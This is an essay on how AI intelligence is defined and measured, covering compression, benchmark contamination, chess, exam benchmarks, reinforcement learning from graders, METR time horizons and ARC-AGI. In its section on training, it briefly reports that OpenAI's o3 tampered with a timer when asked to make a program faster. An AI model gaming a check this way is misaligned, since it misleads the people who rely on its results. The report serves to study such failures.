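Some researchers make the stronger claim that intelligence consists of prediction, and that prediction is therefore more than a convenient way to test it. They usually argue from data compression. In 1948, the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that if a predictor gives the next word a probability p, an ideal code can record that word in −log₂(p) bits. A word given a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a word given one eighth takes 3 bits. Better predictions therefore produce smaller files. If a detective story ends with the murderer's name, a system would have to work out who did it to predict the last word.

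In 2006, Marcus Hutter offered a €50,000 prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, because he thought a program would need some understanding of the text to do it well. In 2023, he, Joel Veness and others at DeepMind tested Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, as a compressor. It shrank pieces of ImageNet photographs to less than half their original size, while PNG, a standard image format, reduced them to 58.5%. The result is striking for a language model, but the comparison leaves out the size of Chinchilla itself, which is far larger than the files it compressed.

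The average number of bits per word, which researchers call the loss, became the main quantity that AI companies tracked as they built larger models. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls in a regular way as computing power grows, provided that the model and its training data grow to match. In their formula, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing, so ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

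A lower loss matters mainly because it generally brings other abilities with it. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it more than four times as much text. Chinchilla had a lower loss and scored 67.5% on the MMLU benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60%. In 2024, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about thirty models and found a correlation of about 0.95 between how well a model compressed new text and its average score on twelve benchmarks.

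That is good evidence that prediction and ability go together in language models, but it doesn't make them the same thing. A perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce human mistakes. Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked models questions that people often get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The largest models, which were better at predicting what people say, were generally the least truthful.

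### Shortcuts and leaked questions

A system can also get unseen examples right for a bad reason, which researchers call shortcut learning. To build one of the datasets that GLUE later used, researchers gave workers a sentence and asked them to write a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. Workers who needed a contradiction often just added a word like "nobody" or "never". In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program to identify the relation from the second sentence alone. It was right 53% of the time, when guessing would have scored about a third. Splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't prevent this, because the workers' habits appear in both.

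Image recognition has similar problems. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues replaced the fur of a cat in a picture with elephant skin, networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify it as an elephant. One scoring rule also gave full marks if any of a system's five guesses was correct. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a system could therefore answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" and get full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

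Contamination, where test questions leak into the training data, is a bigger worry with language models. OpenAI tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The company compared scores on questions with and without overlaps and found little difference on most tests. Outsiders can rarely run this check. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that a benchmark score always mixes a system's capacity with its exposure to the material, and that nobody can separate the two afterwards because companies keep their training data private. This seems a little too pessimistic, since researchers can write new questions after a model has finished training.

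Information about a test's hidden answers can leak even if nobody copies the questions. A team learns from each score whether its latest change helped, so enough attempts gradually reveal something about the answers. In 2015, the ImageNet organisers found that a team at the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit some 200 entries in about six months, when the limit was two a week.

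There is surprisingly little sign that years of ordinary competition have had even a milder version of the same effect. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test with new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did 11 to 14 percentage points worse but stayed in much the same order. The newest models, which had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test, lost the least. Recht's team concluded that the new photographs were slightly different in kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore trust ImageNet's rankings much more than its error rates. But *BioBench* (2025) reports that, among models that get at least 75% of ImageNet right on the first guess, the ranking is a poor guide to which will do best at tasks such as identifying pressed plants or individual beluga whales.

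### Can a benchmark be general?

Raji and colleagues criticised the claims people made about the scores. They compared ImageNet and GLUE to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that promises to hold everything in the whole wide world but has some rather arbitrary rooms. ImageNet's creators had described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but about 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% from China. GLUE's creators chose its tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly according to licensing and file formats, without a theory of language to guide them. Microsoft nonetheless called its winning SuperGLUE score an "important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues wanted researchers to return to narrow tests with a clear practical purpose, and to study a system's errors to learn about its broader abilities.

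They also argued that no dataset could ever measure general ability, because every dataset is finite and reflects somebody's choices. But this reasoning would also rule out opinion polls, which are finite and still work if the pollster samples properly. Their objection to how researchers chose the tasks is much stronger, and later evidence supports it.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for such weaknesses systematically. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences for work on language-model benchmarks, which left 2,189. A language model screened out most of these, and 29 experts read the rest and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, how it did so and what its creators concluded.

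About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from easily available datasets. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or error estimates to compare models, and about 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers had to make judgement calls, and when two of them read the same paper they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also missed benchmarks that companies published independently. Even if the 16% figure is somewhat wrong as a result, most of the papers still lacked statistical tests or error estimates for comparing models.

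### Broad ability from predicting text

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig answered this kind of doubt in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that language models could do many things nobody had trained them to do, and were therefore already general, though often not very good. Agüera y Arcas repeated the argument to Musser in September 2026. He regards intelligence and generality as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People differ in this respect, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess.

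The reply is a good answer to the idea that training on one narrow task must produce a narrow system. It is a weaker defence of the benchmarks, because a model can have broad abilities that a particular test measures badly. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, had a different objection. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better. On the pattern-recognition view this is irrelevant, since an error rate doesn't measure how many examples the system needed.

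Some evidence suggests that a belief in prediction steered OpenAI, in addition to the data and computing power that made it practical. In 2017 Sutskever, one of the company's founders, and two colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that a single unit inside it had learned to track whether a review was favourable, although nobody had given it labels for this. OpenAI released the first GPT model the following year and then made each successor much larger. Google had more computing power and data, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of network that GPT uses. If resources alone had determined who pursued this approach, Google would probably have been the first to commit so heavily to predicting the next word.

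## Intelligence as solving hard problems

The researchers who founded AI in the 1950s started from the idea that a system shows intelligence by solving problems that people give it. This differs from the idea of next-word prediction, which OpenAI committed itself to in the late 2010s. Most of the benchmarks that AI companies quote when they launch a model still test whether it can solve stated problems.

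### Search guided by a test

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they report that they gave it 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and it proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute. The program could reuse any theorem it had already proved, and this helped it a great deal. When the researchers erased the earlier results, it failed on a theorem that had taken it ten seconds before. When they restored one earlier theorem as a hint, it found a proof in fifteen minutes.

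A computer could look for proofs by trying every possibility, but Newell and colleagues estimated that their best such method would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that their program, the Logic Theorist, proved in minutes. The Logic Theorist was faster because it used heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying.

Newell and Simon later stated the idea in general terms in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the published version of a 1975 lecture. They wrote that stating a problem means specifying a test that any solution must pass and a generator that produces candidates. For the equation AX + B = CX + D, the test is to substitute a value for X and check whether the two sides match. A poor generator tries one number after another, while a better one subtracts CX and B from both sides, divides by A − C, and reaches the answer without a wrong guess.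 So the amount of searching doesn't measure intelligence, because a system that knows what to do hardly needs to search.

Newell and Simon also wrote that researchers measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends in the face of difficulty. This closely resembles Legg and Hutter's definition, but their formula adds up results over every possible environment, while Newell and Simon's measure requires somebody to pick the problems. AI largely advances by tackling one task after another, as Newell observed in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983), and for decades the most prominent task was chess.

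### Why chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the first article on the subject, Claude Shannon gave four reasons for choosing chess. The rules and the goal are precise, the game is neither trivial nor impossibly hard, its separate squares and moves suit a digital machine, and people generally think that playing it well requires thought. Success would therefore force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking".

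A computer cannot play chess by working out every possible game. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. Shannon calculated that a computer checking a million games a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He proposed looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions reached, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on. The program would assume that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the machine. A "type A" program would examine every sequence of moves to a fixed depth. A "type B" program would follow only the promising ones, which is closer to what Newell and Simon meant by intelligence.

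Type A became the dominant approach to computer chess. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, attributes this partly to hardware, since faster computers made type A programs stronger without any new ideas. He also points to the culture of chess. The game already had prestige, tournaments, a standard notation and numerical ratings, so researchers could show steady progress when most of AI had little to show. After a type A program won the computer championships of the early 1970s, researchers almost completely gave up on type B.

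Chess is one of the better examples of a test changing what researchers built, because they chose the game first and its tournaments then rewarded exhaustive search over other methods. Cheaper computing would probably have favoured exhaustive search anyway, though perhaps not in other games. Go has far too many possible moves for it to work well.

John McCarthy, who helped found the field, was scathing about what computer chess had become. Researchers liked to call chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. In *AI as Sport* (1997), McCarthy compared computer chess to what genetics might have become if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing since 1910. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

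### What Deep Blue settled

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 480 chess chips that examined an average of 126 million positions a second during its longer searches. Kasparov could examine about three a second, according to the American Physical Society.

IBM's company history *Deep Blue* attributes the machine's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov to brute force, and most people remember it that way. The machine's builders give a more mixed account. Their program searched some lines of play much further than others, which reduced the depth everywhere else by about two half-moves. They also spent most of the year before the match on the evaluation function, the part that scores positions. They added some of its more than 8,000 features because of specific mistakes the machine had made in its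 1996 games against Kasparov.

Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov showed that a computer could beat the world chess champion. It also showed that Newell and Simon had been too pessimistic in thinking that large searches had become a much less promising way to play good chess. The win showed almost nothing about general intelligence, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

Many people reacted as Shannon had predicted, by narrowing their concept of thinking. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already done so in 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue played Kasparov. He said, in a remark Ensmenger quotes, that he had once thought chess required thought but now realised it didn't, because a player can bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He wrote in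 *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that saying Deep Blue doesn't think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't fly because its wings don't flap.

People have stopped describing so many tasks as requiring intelligence once machines mastered them that the habit has a name, the AI effect. One reason they do this is that a machine's method looks mechanical once somebody explains it. This is a bad reason because, as McDermott pointed out, any real explanation of intelligence must eventually reach parts that are not intelligent, as neurons presumably are not. A good reason is that a machine can have a skill without the broader ability people took it to indicate, as Deep Blue showed with chess. Chess then had poor construct validity as a test of machine intelligence, however well it worked for people. McDermott first called Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow, but settled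 on "a little bit" intelligent.

### Harder questions

Since about 2020, researchers have mostly tested models with exam questions instead of games, and have written harder questions whenever models caught up. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them, while a computer science doctoral student who didn't much like mathematics solved about 40%. The best models now solve nearly all of them. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

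GPQA, from 2023, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that people couldn't answer them with a search engine. Skilled people from other fields got 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with full use of the web, and experts in the right field got 65%. GPQA Diamond is a harder selection of 198 questions. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists GPQA Diamond scores of 96.0% for Astra and 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference of one or two questions.

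Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions from many academic fields. Its organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, and those models scored below 10%. With tools such as web search, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 now scores 65.0% and Astra 57.2%.

SWE-bench, from October 2023, applies the same idea to software. It has 2,294 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects, and a model solves one if the program works correctly after its changes. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of them. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that people had checked. OpenAI stopped reporting results on that version in February 2026, citing faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions, and its Astra announcement lists newer coding tests instead.

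The most striking rise was on FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the top level, Tier 4, as research-level mathematics. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of that level in late 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% in March 2026, and Astra solved 97.6% six months later. Tier 4 has about forty problems, so Astra missed about one.

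Part of that rise may come from corrections to the test, because the 38% and the 97.6% come from different versions. Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). In one sample problem from the old version, several models had been giving the right answer to a question that Epoch had misstated (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). Epoch now also has an initiative to audit benchmarks (Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

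Another worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on the two groups of problems and gives no sign that access helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. With so few problems, the difference could easily be chance, and the figures are for GPT-5.4 Pro rather than Astra.

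Answers to unsolved problems can't be leaked, and Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. When OpenAI launched the model, it published two results about the gaps between prime numbers. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. It also improved a term that had been unchanged for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps.

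Epoch has turned this kind of achievement into a benchmark. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Burnham, 2026) presents 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. A system must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch needs no answer key because the proof checker is the test, in Newell and Simon's sense.

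### How a test becomes a training method

The same property that makes these problems good for testing, an answer that a program can check, also makes them good for training:

1. A company collects problems with checkable answers. In mathematics the answer might be a number, and in programming it might be code that has to pass a set of tests.
2. A program compares each attempt with the right answer or runs the tests. This is the grader.
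3. The model attempts each problem several times, and the grader gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The company adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the others.
5. The company repeats this with many thousands of problems and replaces the ones that have become too easy.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each correct attempt then scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below, and training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Companies,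 like benchmark writers, therefore always need problems near the limit of what their models can do.

In Newell and Simon's terms, training uses the test to improve the generator. They had to write their heuristics by hand, whereas a reasoning model learns its own from millions of graded attempts. The weakness is that training reinforces whatever the grader rewards. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the timer when asked to make a program run faster.

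This is strong evidence that a test's format can shape what companies build, but weaker evidence that a definition of intelligence can. A company can train on mathematics and code because they are easy to grade, without believing that intelligence consists of solving problems. Shannon, too, chose chess partly for convenience.

### Why the scores are uneven

If training improves what a program can grade, models should be strongest where grading is easy. The results for Astra look like this at first:

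| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| ExploitBench (attacks on known software flaws) | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |

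These percentages aren't comparable across tests, however, because test designers decide how hard to make each one. Scores on a new test usually start low. A year before Astra, FrontierMath scores would have looked like proof that AI was bad at mathematics. Low scores may also be partly due to faulty questions, which Epoch found even in a collection that experts had written and vetted.

The two ExploitBench results count against a simple version of the theory. It is easy to check whether a software attack works, so ease of grading doesn't explain why Astra's score falls from 100% to 39.0% when the flaws are recent. OpenAI built the newer set because models might have read about the older flaws. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit.

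The AutomationBench results also suggest that training can improve how well models do office work. Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score, and OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments. Long tasks would also lower scores even if each step were easy. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will finish a 20-step task only 36% of the time.

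Companies' priorities also matter. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) reports scores on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, a record, but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Programs can grade work in both subjects, so the difference must come from something else, such as the data each company has or the customers it wants.

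Judging one piece of work in several ways gives better evidence for the theory. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten research problems and had 30 experts grade the results. Astra solved seven, but only four of its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. The best system, a harness called ProofCouncil that runs on Astra, solved nine at a cost of $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone, but a third of its answers got a negative average score for writing quality. Mathematicians have to judge writing and citation themselves, and both lag behind correctness, which a program can often check. Citation had still improved substantially since the previous round in June. The best model in that round solved six or seven of the ten problems, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

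So ease of grading probably explains some of the unevenness, especially the gap between correctness and clarity. The difference between 97.6% on one test and 41.4% on another is poor evidence for this explanation, because too many other things differ between the two results.

### From difficulty to length

In March 2025 METR proposed measuring the size of very different tasks in a common unit, the time each takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

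METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled people to do them while it records the time. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^k has to equal 0.25, so if k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, closely matches this ratio, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%.

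METR at first found that horizons doubled about every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling in less than four months. The post predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets, because they will no longer be able to expand its use so quickly.

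In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours, which it later lowered to about 12. The 80% horizon was only about one hour. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* found this odd, since the two figures had previously moved together. In the formula, k has fallen to roughly half its earlier value. The model sometimes finishes tasks that take a person days, but it fails more short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest. The 80% horizon is therefore more useful to a company that needs reliable work.

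METR is also running out of long tasks. Its first estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 6 to 98 hours, and in May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon* describes the same problem in measuring what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the curve used to estimate its time horizon was poorly suited to the data.

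Critics also doubt that human time is a good unit. An hour of copying figures counts the same as an hour of finding a subtle bug, although the first may be trivial for a computer. METR's estimates also depend on whom it times and which tasks it chooses. In its original study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a program as the people who maintained it. In early 2026, an estimate based on WeirdML, a collection of unusual machine-learning problems, gave horizons almost four times as long as METR's, though both grew at a similar rate.

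Most of METR's tasks have automatic graders, so the time horizon partly measures the kind of work that reinforcement learning improves most. To test how much this matters, METR gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff read the code, they found that none of it could have been accepted by a project without further work. Some of it lacked documentation and some was hard to read. Newer models may well do better, but the trend in time horizons can't show whether they do, because it comes mainly from tasks that a program grades.

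## Intelligence as learning new skills efficiently

A time horizon, like an exam score, measures what a model can do but not how much practice it needed first. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, thought this omission undermined most AI tests. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. IBM's engineers wrote much of what they knew about chess into Deep Blue. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of *Dota 2* before it beat the world champions. People learn either game with far less practice, so Chollet proposed defining and measuring intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to become good at a task nobody prepared it for.

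Legg and Hutter had left efficiency out of their definition, but their example of efficiency was about brain size, while Chollet meant how much practice a learner needs. A rat that learned a maze in one visit would seem cleverer than one that needed a hundred, even if both ended up running it equally fast.

### Correcting for knowledge and practice

In simplified form, Chollet's formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of D / (P + E)

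- D is how hard the task is to generalise to. It is the share of the solution, between 0 and 1, that a system couldn't get just by finding the simplest rule that fits its practice examples.
- P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system already had at the start.
- E is experience, the relevant information that practice supplied, measured on the same scale. A lesson that the system fails to absorb counts again when it comes round again, so E can exceed 1.

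Suppose two systems reach the same level of skill at a task for which D is 0.6, so they would get equal marks on an ordinary benchmark. Both start with a fifth of the solution, so P is 0.2. The first learns the rest from practice, with an E of 0.4, and scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 1. The second needs seven times as much practice, so its E is 2.8 and it scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 2.8), or 0.2.

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's cannot be calculated exactly, because it measures all three quantities by the length of the shortest program that does the task. It also leaves out computing power, time and energy, though Chollet noted that they could be added. ARC Prize, a foundation he later set up with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, turned his definition into a standard for AGI, which it describes as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

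*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue about Chollet's paper. One speaker doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning efficiently, but accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of it. That seems right. A person who learns slowly and then makes excellent decisions for forty years has something most people would call intelligence, but it counts for little in Chollet's formula.

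### A puzzle worked through

Since Chollet couldn't measure priors (P) and experience (E) directly, he designed a test intended to keep them the same for everyone. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

A solver should need no knowledge beyond what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which children have from birth or acquire very early. It includes counting, simple geometry such as symmetry, and the ideas that objects persist, that they can collide, and that some things pursue goals. The puzzles contain no words or cultural conventions.

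In one of the public puzzles, a grid of three cells by three becomes a grid of nine by nine. One of the examples looks like this, with X for a coloured cell and a dot for a black one:

```
X . X        X . X   . . .   X . X
. . .        . . .   . . .   . . .
. X .        . X .   . . .   . X .
```

             . . .   . . .   . . .
             . . .   . . .   . . .
             . . .   . . .   . . .

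             . . .   X . X   . . .
             . . .   . . .   . . .
             . . .   . X .   . . .
```

The rule is to replace each coloured cell in the small grid with a copy of the whole grid, and each black cell with an empty block. A solver needs the other examples to work this out, because this one also fits a rule of copying the small grid into the two top corners and the middle of the bottom row. The other examples have copies in different places, which rules that out. The examples also come in several colours, which shows that the colour doesn't matter. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid and has to get all 81 cells right.

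People take about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle in this first version. The test keeps prior knowledge equal only if the solver hasn't already practised on thousands of similar puzzles.

### How the first two versions fell

A public contest in 2020 drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the latest version of the test. This kind of search dominated for the next three years. Language models did worse. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model from 2024, solved about 5%. In the 2024 contest, which offered more than $1 million, the best entry scored 53.5% using test-time training, in which a system adjusts its network to a puzzle's examples before answering.

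OpenAI went well past that in December 2024 with o3, an early reasoning model. ARC Prize gave it 100 hidden puzzles, which ordinary people had solved for about $5 each. At the cheaper of two settings, o3 solved 75.7% of them for about $20 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computing, it solved 87.5%, at an implied cost of roughly $3,400 a puzzle. ARC Prize later raised its estimates about tenfold, to perhaps $30,000 a puzzle at the higher setting, after OpenAI priced a comparable model much higher than expected.

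Chollet's formula doesn't count computing, so o3's computing bill doesn't lower its intelligence by his definition. But the bill does show that developers can raise a score by spending more on computing, as well as by using more data. ARC Prize now plots cost beside every score, and the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

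ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, so an average puzzle takes a person about five minutes. The version of o3 that OpenAI released that April solved only about 3%, and the winners of the 2025 contest, a team from Nvidia, scored 24%. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Contest entries have to run offline, but Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85% threshold that December and that the best, Yi-Chia Chen's, scored 91.25%.

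The foundation suspects that part of this progress came from practice. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful attempts and repeat this over millions of puzzles. The hidden puzzles are then similar to ones the model has trained on, even if they are new to people.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to make this kind of preparation harder. It has 135 small games, of which only 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. To check that the games differed enough from each other, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too alike.

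The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo moves and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover, for example, that one game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

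The score depends on the number of actions used:

Level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25% for that level. If it takes 50, it gets 4%, and ARC Prize stops the run at that point to save money. Later levels count for more than early ones, and the final score is the average over all the games. An AI could therefore score 60% by finishing every game somewhat inefficiently, so the score isn't the percentage of games finished.

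Actions are a reasonable stand-in for E, because each one gives the player new information about the game, and ARC-AGI-3 counts them from the first move. But the score doesn't account for thinking, so a model can work through thousands of possible moves before making one without changing its score. Human players had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize measured human performance by testing 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed every level on their first attempt.

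ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists all 342 recorded attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People finished the game in 145 of those attempts, or about 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

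ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's performance on each level as the baseline. It switched to the median player's performance because the old baseline depended too much on luck. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a single lucky run set a baseline that reasoning alone couldn't meet. At the same time, ARC Prize raised the cap on each level's efficiency from 100% to 115% of the baseline. Under the old cap, one poor level could keep a player's overall score below 100% even if they beat the baseline on nearly every level.

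The foundation calculated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point, but AI systems scored close to zero at the time. The baseline matters far more for a system near human level. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player needs 15, an AI that takes 15 would score 44% against the old baseline and 100% against the new one. The median also covers only people who completed the level, so it reflects a better result than a typical person who tries the level would get.

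### Two scores for one model

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model, 0.50%. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same 55 private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

They differ because of the harness, the software around a model during a test, which determines what the model can see, remember and use. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model receives its own earlier replies at each turn but not the hidden reasoning behind them, so it has to write down anything it will need later. Astra developed a compact shorthand for noting where each control was and what it did. In the other harness, the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's system keeps the hidden reasoning between turns and condenses it when it gets too long.

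OpenAI had made this point in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that a model able to solve open mathematical problems did so badly at simple puzzle games. It tripled GPT-5.6's score by keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long histories, without changing the model itself.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the memory its maker designed for it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The amount of reasoning mattered much less with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting turned off, while its scores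 in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

Later models show the same gap, and the choice of harness changes which model scores highest. The Standard scores for the last three models below come from Faisal, and the best scores come from ARC Prize. The best scores for the OpenAI and Google models are those with the Provider Adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
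| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

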